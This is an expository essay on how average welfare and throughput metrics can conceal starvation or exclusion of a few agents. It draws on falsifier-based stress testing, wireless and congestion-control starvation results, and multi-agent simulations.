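# Aggregate welfare and throughput metrics that hide concentrated harm

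## Welfare scores, aggregate metrics and automated search for failures

In road networks, power grids, online markets and groups of AI agents, many participants compete for a scarce resource, and shared rules determine who gets how much. Operators usually judge such systems by a single number, often mean welfare (the average of how well the participants do) or throughput (the total work, data or trade completed per unit of time). Either number can be high while a few participants get nothing. This matters most when a program searches for the system's weak points in simulation, because the search finds only the failures that its objective measures.

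The *welfare vector* w = (w₁, …, wₙ) lists one welfare score for each of the n agents or people in a simulated run. A score can be anything that stands in for how well an agent does, such as litres of water, income, frames of video per second, or minutes of delay with a minus sign. An *aggregate metric* M(w) is a single number that a tester computes from the whole welfare vector or from total output.

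*Concentrated harm* is a large loss that falls on a small share of the agents or people. It can take the form of *starvation*, where an agent stays in the system but gets almost none of the resource it needs, or *exclusion*, where the system shuts an agent out or deactivates it. A starved agent still has a low score in the vector of welfare scores, but an excluded agent may disappear from the records and have no score. A careful tester therefore fixes the vector's length at the start of the run and keeps an entry for every excluded agent.

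A run lasts many steps but the vector has only one entry per agent, so each agent's outcomes must be summarised over time before any metric is applied. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of how this can change the result. A controller assigns a task to two agents, twice. An agent that takes the whole task bears a cost of 10 and the other bears none; if they split it, each bears 8. If they take turns, each agent's total cost over both rounds is 10, against 16 under splitting, so taking turns looks better for both. But if each round is scored separately by the cost to its worse-off agent, splitting looks better, at 8 a round against 10. Adding up outcomes over time can likewise hide a spell of starvation that lasts half a run.

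### Comparing one agent with another

Computing M(w) requires some way of comparing different agents' scores, because the formula combines them. A comparison of *levels* shows who is worse off, while a comparison of *differences* weighs one agent's gain against another's loss. Either comparison can be possible without the other. If a hospital and a games server both lose power, everyone can see that the hospital is worse off, but nobody can say by how much. If two traders each lose 100 dollars, a tester may treat the losses as equal without knowing which trader was better off to begin with.

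List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, defines both comparisons precisely. A level comparison states that person i's welfare in one situation is at least as high as person j's in another. A difference comparison gives the ratio between i's gain or loss from one change and j's gain or loss from another. List adds a comparison against a shared zero line, which sorts people into those above it, on it and below it. Claims of starvation depend on this line, because "this agent gets nothing" is equally serious for every agent only if zero means the same for all of them.

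Economists have long doubted that comparing welfare between people means anything. List cites Lionel Robbins, who held in 1932 that nobody can compare the satisfactions of two people, and Kenneth Arrow, who built his theory of collective choice on a similar view. List accepts that people's observable behaviour fits many ways of assigning welfare to them, which give different answers about who is better off. But translation between languages has the same problem, and people translate anyway, because long-standing conventions settle what the evidence leaves open. Conventions can settle welfare comparisons too, for instance if people agree to treat some observable quantity as a fixed stand-in for welfare.

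In a simulation, the modeller always decides how one person's welfare compares with another's, because the modeller writes the rule that assigns the scores. That decision can be a bad one. In *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025) think engineers often assume, without noticing, that both levels and differences of welfare are comparable between people. A water authority may not know how a farm's yield depends on its water. An hour of travel is worth different amounts to different people, and customers who report their own electricity needs can exaggerate. Adding up everyone's costs despite these problems can lead to very long waits for ride-hailing customers in remote areas, or deepen energy poverty.

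The metrics a designer may use depend on which comparisons between agents' scores are meaningful. Hall and colleagues set out the classical results for rankings that meet three conditions: an outcome that is better for every agent ranks higher, the ranking of two outcomes depends only on the scores in those two, and small errors in the scores do not make the ranking jump. If only levels are comparable and all agents count alike, the metric must be the score at a fixed position when agents are ordered from worst-off to best-off. Adding a mild preference for transfers to the worse-off leaves only the worst-off agent's score. If only differences are comparable, the metric must be a sum, possibly weighted. If neither levels nor differences are comparable, one agent must dictate the ranking, unless the designer relaxes the second condition and names a benchmark outcome, such as no service at all.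 The designer can then use the Nash product, which multiplies together every agent's gain over the benchmark. The agents' scales need not match, because doubling one agent's scale doubles the product for every outcome and leaves the ranking unchanged. If levels and differences are both comparable, the designer may take the mean and add a term for inequality.

*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) explains that the benchmark works because it compares each agent's improvement only with that agent's own starting point. Full comparability is the other extreme, and lets rules use both welfare levels and welfare differences. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, finds that even these rules must ignore a range of distributional issues.

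In an engineered system, the choice of welfare function can determine which users get too little. Hall and colleagues simulate a server that divides a fixed power budget among three video streams on a wireless channel, and they measure welfare in frames per second. Maximising the sum sends the power to whichever streams turn it into frames most efficiently and starves the others. Maximising the minimum pushes towards equal frame rates, however inefficient that is. Maximising the Nash product gives each stream equal power, as long as none has reached its full 30 frames per second.

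### How a falsifier works

A *falsifier* is a program that searches for a scenario in which the system under test fails. The *system under test* is the set of agents, rules and platform that the tester is checking for failures. A *scenario* is the starting conditions and disturbances that the tester may vary in one simulated run. The approach comes from testing aircraft, cars and other machines, where serious failures are too rare to find by chance and a real trial could kill someone.

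*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this kind of search from formal verification, which tries to prove that no disturbance can make the system fail. A falsifier looks for a counterexample, a concrete run in which the system fails. If it finds none, the system may still be unsafe, and the Stanford AI Lab considers it an open problem in the field how much confidence such a search should give.

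This method suits some failures better than others, because a single run can show that a bad event happened but not that a good event will never happen. Corso and colleagues describe this in their survey as the distinction between safety and liveness properties. If the tester defines starvation as "this agent never gets served", a single run cannot show it, because the agent might be served one step after the simulation stops. Adding a deadline fixes the problem. One of the survey's examples requires a vehicle to come within 10 feet of its goal in the next 100 seconds, and a tester can similarly require that every agent receive at least one unit within 1,000 steps.

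*Adaptive stress testing* is a well-developed method for such searches. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was then developing. A simulator contains the system under test and its environment. An adversary, a program that learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, picks a disturbance at each time step, such as wind, sensor noise or the behaviour of other vehicles. The simulator then advances one step and returns the probability of that disturbance, whether a failure has occurred, and how close the run has come to one. Each run ends at a failure or a time limit, and over many runs the adversary shifts towards choices that earned more reward.

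The adversary does not need access to the system's internals. Lee and colleagues received the ACAS X software as a compiled program with a hidden internal state, and their adversary steered the simulation only by choosing seeds for its random-number generator.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the *most probable* path to a failure, given a model of how probable each disturbance is, because in many settings an adversary can nearly always force some failure. Lee and colleagues mention an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane at the last moment. The crash is real, but the designers of the other car learn very little from it. Similarly, a tester who may cut off any agent's supply can starve any agent in any system. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, warn that the method requires accurate models of everyone in the scenario, and that the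 search can get stuck on a solution that is best only among its near neighbours.

The reward is what steers the search. In the version that Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, use, the adversary gets

- 0 when the system fails;
- log p(x) for each disturbance x along the way, where p(x) is the likelihood of x;
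- −α − β × distance if the run ends short of failure, where the distance measures how far from failure it ended and α and β are large positive constants.

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. If two independent disturbances each have a probability of 0.1, their joint probability is 0.01. The natural logarithm of 0.1 is about −2.3, and adding it twice gives about −4.6, the logarithm of 0.01. An adversary that maximises the sum of the logarithms therefore also maximises the probability of the whole path.

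The closing penalty helps mainly before the adversary has found its first failure. Its distance term distinguishes between harmless runs of equal probability, so the adversary can build on the one that came nearer to failure. Since α is very large, even an improbable failure scores higher than a run without one, and among failures the more probable path scores higher. Lee and colleagues assign a non-negative constant reward to a failure, while Julian and colleagues assign zero, but the order of preference is the same.

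Julian and colleagues tried this on a neural network that steers a simulated Cessna along a taxiway using camera images. They counted a run as a failure if the aircraft strayed more than 10 metres from the centre line. In 400 random runs without an adversary, the aircraft was never much more than a metre off after 20 seconds. They then let the adversary change the brightness of each pixel slightly. In the simplest set-up, changes of up to 2.7% of the brightness range caused no failure. At 2.8%, the adversary pushed the aircraft off the taxiway in 26 steps, with a total log-likelihood of about −126. At 4%, it took 11 steps, with a total of about −98. Each of the larger changes was less likely, but the adversary needed fewer of them, so the shorter path was more likely overall. That could be a drawback in welfare tests, because starvation is often slow and every further step with a probability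 below one adds another negative term to the total.

The variables an adversary controls also limit which failures it can find. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, let the adversary steer several ships at once against a vessel with a collision-avoidance system. An earlier version of the method, with one hostile ship, had produced near-collisions but no collisions.

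*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes stress tests that put whole multi-agent systems through challenging scenarios to show how one agent's erratic behaviour spreads to the others. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) take the perspective of financial regulation. They argue that when many agents run on the same underlying model, a single fault affects all of them at once, so the main risk lies in the population and testing one agent will miss it.

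### How the metric defines failure and distance

There is little dispute about what counts as a failure for aircraft. Koren and colleagues count a near mid-air collision when two planes pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. For a self-driving car at a crosswalk, the failure is a collision with the pedestrian, and distance is measured between the car and the pedestrian at the end of the run.

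A population of agents has no obvious failure event, so the tester has to choose an aggregate metric M and a *failure threshold* θ. If low values of the metric are bad, a run fails when M(w) falls below θ, and any other run ends at a distance of M(w) − θ from failure. M and θ therefore determine both which runs fail and how close the others came to failing. Corso and colleagues describe the same double role in general terms, where a single cost function guides the search and, together with a threshold, determines which runs count as counterexamples.

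In a simple example, four agents go through two runs with equally probable disturbances. In the first run, every agent ends with a score of 7. In the second, three agents end with 9.5 and the fourth with 0. If the tester uses the average score, with a failure threshold of 6, neither run fails. The second run is farther from failure because its average is 7.125, so the adversary gets a higher reward for the first run and will learn to favour runs like it. If the tester instead uses the lowest score, with a threshold of 1, and the agents and simulator stay the same, the second run is a failure and gets the top reward, while the first ends 6 points away from failure.

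The threshold also hides how bad a failure is. Lee and colleagues state that their reward does not distinguish degrees of failure, so once the adversary has found one, it works only on making the path more probable. A run that starves one agent and a run that starves fifty get the same reward of zero at the end, provided both cross the threshold. The search then favors whichever is more likely, which in many systems will be the milder failure.

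### Five test cases

Several metrics could replace the average, including the minimum, inequality indices such as the Gini coefficient, and the tail mean, which averages over the worst-off fraction of agents. We can compare them using an example in which 100 agents each start with a welfare score of 10 and a scenario leaves the group in one of five states.

| Case | Welfare vector at the end of the run | Change from the start |
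|---|---|---|
| A | All 100 agents have 9 | Everyone loses 1 |
| B | 95 agents have 10.5 and 5 have 0 | 95 agents gain 0.5 each; 5 lose everything |
| C | 99 agents have 10.1 and one has 0 | 99 agents gain 0.1 each; one loses everything |
| D | 99 agents have 10 and one has 1,000 | Nobody loses; one agent gains 990 |
| E | All 100 agents have 2 | Everyone loses 8 |

The scores are comparable in levels and in differences, and a zero means that the agent gets nothing. These assumptions are generous, and real systems will often not meet them, but they keep the focus on the metrics.

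B and C show concentrated harm. In both, everyone outside the harmed group ends up slightly better off, as can happen when the remaining agents divide what the harmed group used to get. The zeros can stand for starvation, or for exclusion if the tester has kept the excluded agents in the vector. A and E spread their losses evenly and differ only in size, so they test whether a metric detects a loss that everyone shares.

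Most people would probably want an alarm at B, C and E. Whether A deserves one depends on how much a point of welfare matters in the system being measured. D is harder to judge. Nobody has lost anything, so on a strict reading there is no harm. In a real market, though, an agent with a hundred times the wealth of anyone else might soon use that wealth against the others, and a single welfare vector can't show that danger.

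## How an average or a total conceals harm to a few

### Dilution and compensation

The mean spreads every loss over the whole population. If a share p of the agents each lose L and nothing changes for the rest, the mean falls by pL. In a population of 100, one agent losing all 10 of its points lowers the mean by 0.1. In a population of 10,000, the same loss lowers it by 0.001, which most testers would attribute to chance differences between runs.

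Dilution also means that a search can't report harm below a certain size. Suppose the agents start with a mean of 10 points and the tester sets the failure threshold at a mean of 9.5. If each starved agent loses all 10 of its points and no other agent gains any, the run fails only when more than 5% of the agents starve.

Often, as in cases B and C, the others do gain. If each of the others gains g, the mean changes by (1 − p)g − pL, which is zero when g = pL/(1 − p). When five agents in a hundred lose 10 points each, a gain of about 0.53 for each of the others cancels the loss completely. When one agent loses everything, about 0.1 is enough. Cases B and C sit just short of these values, which is why their means look so healthy:

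| Case | Mean | Distance from a threshold of 9.5 |
|---|---|---|
| E: everyone loses 8 | 2 | fails |
| A: everyone loses 1 | 9 | fails |
| B: five agents lose everything | 9.975 | 0.475 |
| C: one agent loses everything | 9.999 | 0.499 |
| Starting state | 10 | 0.5 |
| D: one agent gains 990 | 19.9 | 10.4 |

A falsifier that minimises the mean picks E, or A if it can't reach E. Starving an agent in case C lowers the mean by 0.001 compared with doing nothing. If the 99 survivors each gained 0.2, starving that agent would raise the mean to 10.098, so the falsifier would avoid starving anyone, as in the earlier example with four agents.

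Raising the threshold doesn't fix the search. To catch C, the tester has to set it above 9.999, and then a run in which all 100 agents lose 0.002 also counts as a failure.

The mean is a standard score for simulated societies. In GovSim, a benchmark in which AI language models harvest a shared resource, the "total gain" score is actually the average gain per agent, as *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains. GovSim reports equality separately, but *Relational Priors* combines all the scores in a weighted mean, so a rise in gain can hide a fall in equality. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) warn that single-number scores can mask problems such as high inequality, and they report four scores side by side.

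A milder case of compensation appears in *Margin Play* (2026), a policy simulation for Brazil's Equatorial Margin, an offshore oil region. Regional welfare differs by only 0.3% between the pessimistic and reference scenarios. In the pessimistic scenario, however, the agent that stands for local communities does 6% better, while an agent labelled ANP, the initials of Brazil's oil regulator, does 27% worse. A reader who saw only the welfare figure would conclude that the two scenarios were nearly the same.

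### Throughput and the cheapest agents

Another problem with throughput is that it counts finished work regardless of who receives it. If some agents take more resources to serve than others, the system can raise its total by not serving the ones that take more.

A server can finish 60 one-second jobs a minute, and more are always waiting. One customer submits a ten-second job. If the server runs that job, it finishes 51 jobs that minute instead of 60. An operator paid by throughput will therefore leave the customer waiting each minute.

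Shortest-job-first scheduling minimises the mean waiting time when job lengths are known and jobs cannot be interrupted, according to *Clairvoyant* (2026), which applies the rule to requests for a language model. But if short jobs keep arriving, a long one may wait indefinitely. *Clairvoyant* therefore adds a time limit, after which a waiting request moves to the front whatever its length. According to *EWSJF* (2026), the server never processes long requests if short ones arrive faster than it can handle them.

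*Beyond Prediction* (2026) tested several schedulers at about 99% of capacity, with 90% short requests and 10% long ones, and none of them starved the long requests. Below capacity, the server eventually finishes all requests, so throughput equals the arrival rate regardless of the order in which it serves them. A falsifier that looks for this kind of starvation must therefore be allowed to push the load above capacity, at least for a while.

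The layout of a system can mean that serving one agent lowers the total. Kai and Liew (2010), in *Temporal Starvation in CSMA Wireless Networks*, describe three radio links in a row, where each transmitter stays silent while it hears a neighbour. The middle link hears both outer links, but the outer links cannot hear each other. The outer links transmit almost all the time and leave the middle link hardly any gap, so the throughputs are near 1, 0 and 1, for a total of 2. If the middle link got half the airtime, both outer links would have to stop for that half, and the total would drop to 1.5. Each second of service to the middle link takes a second from each outer link, so the total is highest when the middle link is starved.

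Throughput can also barely change while the risk of starvation changes a lot. In an Aloha network, an early kind of shared radio channel, nodes transmit at random and their packets sometimes collide. After each collision, a node divides its chance of transmitting by a "backoff factor". Liew, Zhang and Chen (2008), in *Bounded Mean-Delay Throughput and Non-Starvation Conditions in Aloha Network*, calculate that a fully loaded network delivers 0.3466 packets per time slot with a factor of 2, close to the theoretical maximum of 0.3679. With a factor of 1.3757 it delivers 0.3545, about 2% more. An engineer who looked only at throughput would see little reason to change the factor. But to guarantee that no node starves, the load must stay below 0.2158 with a factor of 2, while it can go up to 0.3545 with a factor of 1.3757.

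Groups of learning agents show the same pattern. In the game Clean Up, five agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns nothing. Of the groups trained in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), the most productive gathered 1,530 apples, an average of about 300 per agent, but its poorest member got none. A group that shared the cleaning evenly gathered about 12% fewer apples.

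Some designers see the problem and add a term for survival. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, simulate six AI agents that gather materials for building projects. Every ten turns, an overseer removes the agent that has contributed least. They reject total resources deposited as a naive metric because it ignores both the removals and who does the work. Their replacement is half the completion rate of the projects, plus 0.3 times the share of agents still alive, minus 0.2 times the rate of conflict. This is better, but because it is still a sum, more completed work can offset the loss of an agent. Losing one of the six lowers the score by 0.05, and a rise of ten percentage points in completion restores it. The best rules they found raised the score from 0.249 to 0.556, but four of the six agents were gone at the end, the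 same number as under the old rules.

### Agents missing from the records

Exclusion can remove the harmed agents from the data altogether, whereas dilution and compensation leave them where a better metric could find them. Suppose the platform in case B deactivates the five agents that have nothing, and its logs cover only active agents. The vector now has 95 entries of 10.5. The mean is 10.5, half a point higher than before the harm. The minimum is also 10.5, and the Gini coefficient, an inequality index, is 0, meaning perfect equality. A tester could not detect the harm with any metric computed from this vector.

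The same thing happens without anybody being deactivated when a tester averages waiting times over completed jobs only. The server never takes the ten-second job, so that job never completes and the average leaves out its wait.

Real data sets lose people in this selective way. *Good Question!* (2026) reports an experiment on positive feedback for questions that people post online. By the follow-up, about a fifth of the questions had been deleted. Unanswered questions were more likely to be deleted, so the remaining sample looked better served than the original one. The group without feedback lost 32.8% of its cases, compared with 28.5% in the group with the most feedback. Among the questions that remained, 20.7% of those without feedback had already had an answer at the start, compared with 13.8% of those with the most feedback.

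*Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) points out that a search or recommendation service can improve its average user satisfaction simply because badly served users leave. These losses can also compound. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) works through an example with two groups of 1,000 users each and a classifier that engineers retrain every round to minimise the average error. At first it serves both groups well. Then chance leaves one group slightly worse off, a few more of its members quit, and the next version fits the remaining majority a little better. After 500 rounds almost nobody remains in that group, even though the engineers minimised the average error among their current users in every round.

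A tester who keeps an entry for every excluded agent still has to choose a score for each. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), an experiment on a social media platform, counts users who leave as zero for posts viewed and time spent. Those zeros are accurate, but a zero for welfare would be an assumption, since a user who leaves a hateful platform may be better off elsewhere. Zero is a reasonable score for an agent excluded from a simulated water supply or market that it can't do without. The tester should write the choice down, because all the later numbers depend on it.

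### Averaging over runs

Many simulations involve chance, so a tester may run each scenario many times and average the results. Suppose a scenario always ends in case C but starves a different agent in each of 100 runs. Every agent then gets 10.1 in 99 runs and 0 in one, for an average of 9.999. Averaging each agent's score over the runs and then taking the minimum gives 9.999, which hides the starvation. Taking the minimum in each run and then averaging gives 0, because one agent gets nothing in each run.

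Definitions in the literature often average each agent's returns over runs before calculating welfare. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines minimum welfare as the lowest *expected* return of any agent, which would be 9.999 here. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, argue for scoring each run before averaging. In their example, a coin flip gives one of two users a reward of 1 and the other 0, while an alternative rule gives each user slightly less than 0.5 every time. They score outcomes by the geometric mean, which is zero whenever somebody gets nothing. The coin flip scores higher on expected rewards, at 0.5, but it scores 0 in every actual run, so scoring each run first favours the alternative. For any concave welfare function, meaning one that values a gain less the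 more an agent already has, scoring the averages gives a result at least as high as averaging the scores (Jensen's inequality), so any error makes the system look better than it is.

Time is a third thing to add up over, which increases the number of possible orders. Hall and colleagues apply four of these orders to their task, which two agents must handle twice. Doing it alone costs an agent 10, and splitting it costs each agent 8. The table gives the cost to the worse-off agent under three policies, so lower is better.

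| Order of calculation | Split both times | Take turns | Flip a coin each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average each agent's cost over runs, score each round, add the rounds | 16 | 20 | 10 |
| Score each round of each run, average over runs, add the rounds | 16 | 20 | 20 |
| Add up each agent's costs, average over runs, then score | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| Add up each agent's costs, score each run, then average | 16 | 10 | 15 |

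The coin flip scores 10, 20, 10 or 15 for the same behaviour, depending on the order of calculation. In half the runs, one agent gets both tasks, at a cost of 20, but only the last order scores the coin flip as worse than taking turns. If the tester scores by the sum of costs instead, all four orders agree because a sum is linear, but they all hide the harm to the agent given both tasks.

A falsifier usually avoids this problem because it scores one run at a time. The problem returns if the tester reduces the effect of chance by averaging the agents' scores over repeated runs before applying the metric.

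Still, averaging over runs can help a tester see whether the same agents always lose out. When five agents want one indivisible item, four must go without, but a random draw gives them equal chances. Høgsgaard, Karras and colleagues (2023), in *Optimally Interpolating between Ex-Ante Fairness and Welfare*, call such a draw fair *ex ante*, meaning before anyone knows the result. A system that starves a random agent is arguably less unjust than one that always starves the same agent, and a tester cannot distinguish the two from a single run. Mohamed and colleagues average each agent's return over many episodes for this reason. In their Escape Room game with five agents, three must take a penalty to pull a lever so that the other two can leave with a large reward, and every episode looks equally lopsided. The averages showed that the same agents took the penalty each time.

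Their agents live through all of those episodes, so a good episode can make up for a bad one. Simulated runs of a scenario are more often alternatives, only one of which will happen. An agent that starves in the run that happens gets no benefit from the 99 others in which it would have done well.

### Averaging over time

Kai and Liew distinguish two kinds of starvation in wireless networks. In *equilibrium starvation*, a link always gets almost no throughput, like the middle link of the three. In *temporal starvation*, a link has a good long-term average but sometimes gets almost no throughput for excessively long periods.

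Kai and Liew's example has six links in two groups of three. Links in the same group cannot detect each other's transmissions. When one link transmits, it prevents its neighbours in the other group from transmitting, so the rest of its own group can start. By the time the first link stops, another in its group is probably transmitting, so the other group stays silent. Kai and Liew call this state a *trap*. It lasts until the other group starts transmitting by chance and sets up a trap of its own.

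Each of the six links in this network has an average throughput of about 0.5. So does each link in a network of two links that share the channel smoothly. No inequality index or minimum computed from these long-term averages would distinguish the two networks, since all the averages are equal. Kai and Liew saw the difference by plotting throughput in one-second windows. The two links stay near 0.5, while the six swing between good service and none.

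Time windows are the natural remedy in a welfare test too. The tester scores each agent in each window and records the agent's worst score, or its longest spell without service. The right window length depends on how long an agent can go without service. A voice call fails after a few seconds of silence, whereas a farm can wait days for water. If the window is too short, every agent that briefly waits its turn will seem starved.

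Adding up over time is even riskier when the later benefits are only forecast. Hall and colleagues simulate a controller that shares out electricity among households by planning several steps ahead, carrying out the first step and then planning again. It minimises the largest total cost that any household bears over the planned period. One plan left a household without grid power in the first steps and made up for it later. But the controller carries out only the first step of each plan, so the compensation may never come, and the researchers warn that such a household might never get energy at all.

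### When the mean is the right measure

The mean works well for losses that everyone shares. It falls by 1 in case A and by 8 in case E, which is what each agent lost. It also makes sense for small, reversible losses that fall on different agents each time. If case C happens on 100 consecutive days to 100 different agents, each of them averages 9.999. That average describes their lives fairly if a day without service does no lasting damage, but not if it kills the agent.

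There is also a principled case for adding up welfare, based on a result by the economist John Harsanyi that Hall and colleagues cite. Suppose each person ranks risky prospects by expected utility, society does so too, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every person is. Then society must rank prospects by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. If the weights are equal, this ranking is the same as ranking by the mean. Someone who had an equal chance of being any of the 100 agents would expect 9.975 in case B and 9 in case A, and might sensibly choose B.

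Whether that choice is sensible depends on what the scores measure. Harsanyi's utilities already include how bad it is to end up with nothing, but litres of water and frames per second do not. If total loss is a catastrophe, the utilitarian will give it a score of, say, −100 instead of 0, and the mean of case B drops to 4.975, well below case A. The utilitarian can therefore blame the scores rather than the mean. I think this reply is correct but hard to apply, because the tester has to know how bad starvation is for each kind of agent before the search begins, and usually has only the measurements in litres.

 

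Protecting the worst-off also has drawbacks. In another of the electricity simulations by Hall and colleagues, a power line loses capacity, and minimising the largest cost makes the total bill 13% higher than minimising the sum does. Because of the repeated replanning, it even leaves the hardest-hit household worse off. In their bus example, maximising the total waiting time saved sends more spare buses to the city than to the suburb because more people are waiting there. A rule that treats the two zones as equals gives a city passenger less weight than a suburban one.

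Compensation can also justify using the mean, provided it is actually paid. When 99 agents gain 0.2 each and one loses 10, the winners gain 19.8 in total, so they could repay the loser in full and still be ahead. In cases B and C, the winners' gains fall slightly short of the losers' losses. In B, for example, the winners gain 47.5 and the losers lose 50. But the mean is the same whether or not the winners repay anything, so a tester who relies on this argument should build the repayment into the simulation and score the agents after it.

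## Starvation behind high throughput in networks and among AI agents

The best measurements of starvation hidden by a high total come from computer networks, because engineers can record what every link and connection receives. The evidence on AI agents is newer and more mixed. Some studies recorded an agent or user who fared badly, while others used a total that could not show such harm.

### A wireless network tuned for its total

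Like the radio links that Kai and Liew describe, a Wi-Fi transmitter stays silent while it detects other transmissions. It sends only if the radio power around it is below a limit called the *carrier sensing threshold*. A high threshold lets it send often, but its signal then interferes with others and packets fail to arrive. If the threshold is low, it stays silent at times when it could have sent safely.

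Chau, Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Effective Static and Adaptive Carrier Sensing for Dense Wireless CSMA Networks*, simulated networks of up to 500 links, each with one transmitter and one receiver. They first gave every transmitter the same carrier-sensing threshold and looked for the value that produced the highest total *goodput*, the data that arrives successfully per second. They then tried an adaptive scheme in which each transmitter adjusts its own threshold. A transmitter raises its threshold after it has had to wait for several slots in a row. If it gets no acknowledgements for its packets, it broadcasts a warning, and its neighbours lower their thresholds.

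In a network of 500 links, the setting with the highest total throughput starved 65% of the links, while the adaptive scheme starved 42%. The adaptive scheme delivered at most about 80% of the highest total, so an engineer who compared only totals would have picked the setting that starved 115 more links. Fairness did not always require giving up that much throughput. With other parameters, the adaptive scheme was about as fair in dense networks as the fairest common threshold and delivered 50% more data.

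Chau and colleagues use "starved" loosely. The only cut-off they define is the median goodput of a link under the adaptive scheme. By that definition, about half of the adaptive scheme's own links would count as starved, so the 42% figure seems to rest on some other cut-off. The simulation shows that more links fall behind when the total is highest, but it doesn't show how many got nothing. The harm also falls on most of the links, while the remaining third carries most of the traffic, so it isn't concentrated in the sense used so far.

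### How one flow can starve another

On the internet, many *flows* (streams of packets, such as a download or a video call) share the same link, and nobody assigns them their shares. Each sender runs a *congestion control algorithm*, which adjusts the sending rate to how busy the link appears to be. Older algorithms speed up until packets go missing. Many newer ones, including BBR, which many popular websites use, rely on delay. They measure how long a packet and its acknowledgement take for the round trip, and slow down when a growing queue increases that time.

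In *Starvation in End-to-End Congestion Control* (2022), Arun, Alizadeh and Balakrishnan proved that a large class of these delay-based algorithms cannot always avoid starvation. They had expected some unfairness and hoped to work out how much.

The model has two flows that share one queue, which drains at a constant rate C. A round trip takes a fixed time R when the queue is empty. The network may also delay any packet by up to D seconds, as long as it keeps each flow's packets in order. This extra delay, called *jitter*, represents everything other than the shared queue that slows packets down, such as Wi-Fi equipment that bundles acknowledgements or an operating system busy with another program. In practice, it ranges from a few milliseconds to tens of milliseconds. The model permits any pattern of jitter within the limit and assigns no probabilities, so the theorem concerns the worst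 case.

The theorem covers deterministic algorithms whose round-trip time, on a path without jitter, eventually stays within a narrow range. Let δ be an upper bound on the width of that range for every link above some minimum speed. This bound is zero for Vegas, an algorithm from 1994, and a twentieth of R for the more recent PCC Vivace. When the algorithm has a link to itself, it must also use at least some fixed fraction f of the capacity, though f can be as low as 1%.

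If D is greater than 2δ, then for any ratio s, however large, some starting state and pattern of jitter will give one flow at least s times the throughput of the other. Arun and colleagues call this starvation only because the ratio has no finite limit, so an algorithm that limited the ratio to a million would not count as causing starvation.

Small errors in measured delay can greatly change how fast Vegas sends. Vegas tries to keep a fixed number of its own packets in the queue, for instance four. Four packets of 1,500 bytes (48,000 bits) take 0.5 milliseconds to pass through a link of 96 megabits per second and 0.05 milliseconds to pass through one of 960. So a sender settles at 96 megabits per second if it measures 0.5 milliseconds of queueing delay, and at 960 if it measures 0.05. An error of 0.45 milliseconds can thus change the sending rate tenfold, and Wi-Fi jitter can be many times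 larger than this error.

The proof turns this observation into a general construction that works for any ratio s. Whatever the link speed, the algorithm settles at a round-trip time between R and some fixed maximum. This range contains only a finite number of intervals of some tiny width ε. In an infinite series of link speeds, each s/f times the one before, two speeds, C₁ and C₂, must therefore have their highest settled delays in the same interval. All the delays that the algorithm settles at on these two links then lie within a window of width δ + ε, even though C₂ is much higher than C₁.

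A flow alone on the slow link gets at most C₁. A flow alone on the fast link gets at least f × C₂, which is at least s × C₁. So the second flow is at least s times as fast as the first, though both measured almost the same delays.

The last step puts both flows on one link of speed C₁ + C₂, each in the state it had reached alone. The network then adds jitter so that each flow measures exactly the delays it measured before. Because the algorithm is deterministic, each flow sends at the same rates as before, and the flows stay unequal forever.

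The factor of two in the condition comes from the choice of starting queue length. Jitter can lengthen a delay but cannot shorten it, so the true delay on the shared link must never exceed the delay either flow is supposed to measure. Arun and colleagues therefore start the queue at a length that keeps the true delay δ + ε below a weighted average of the two flows' delays. Since those delays lie within a window of width δ + ε, the true delay is never above either of them and never more than 2(δ + ε) below the higher one. Jitter can make up that difference whenever D is greater than 2δ, because ε can be as small as one likes.

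Total throughput does not reveal the problem in this construction, because the two flows together carry as much on the shared link as they did on two separate links without jitter. A falsifier that controlled the jitter and tried to minimise the total would get no reward for finding this pattern.

### Measured ratios of ten to one

Arun and colleagues also ran real implementations of several algorithms in a network emulator. In each test, two flows with a small difference between them shared a link of 120 megabits per second. The table gives throughput in megabits per second, and the last column gives the two flows' combined throughput as a fraction of the link's capacity.

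| Algorithm | Difference between the two flows | Slower flow | Faster flow | Link capacity in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copa | A single packet of one flow had a round trip of 59 ms instead of 60 | 8.8 | 95 | 87% |
| BBR | Round trips of 40 ms and 80 ms | 8.3 | 107 | 96% |
| PCC Vivace | One flow's acknowledgements arrived only at multiples of 60 ms | 9.9 | 99.4 | 91% |
| PCC Allegro | One flow lost 2% of its packets at random | 10.3 | 99.1 | 91% |

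An operator who watched the total would see a busy, efficient link in every row. The average per flow is between 52 and 58 megabits per second, close to the 60 of a fully used link, but no flow received a rate close to that average. The ratios would have been even higher without the emulator's timing noise, which affected both flows.

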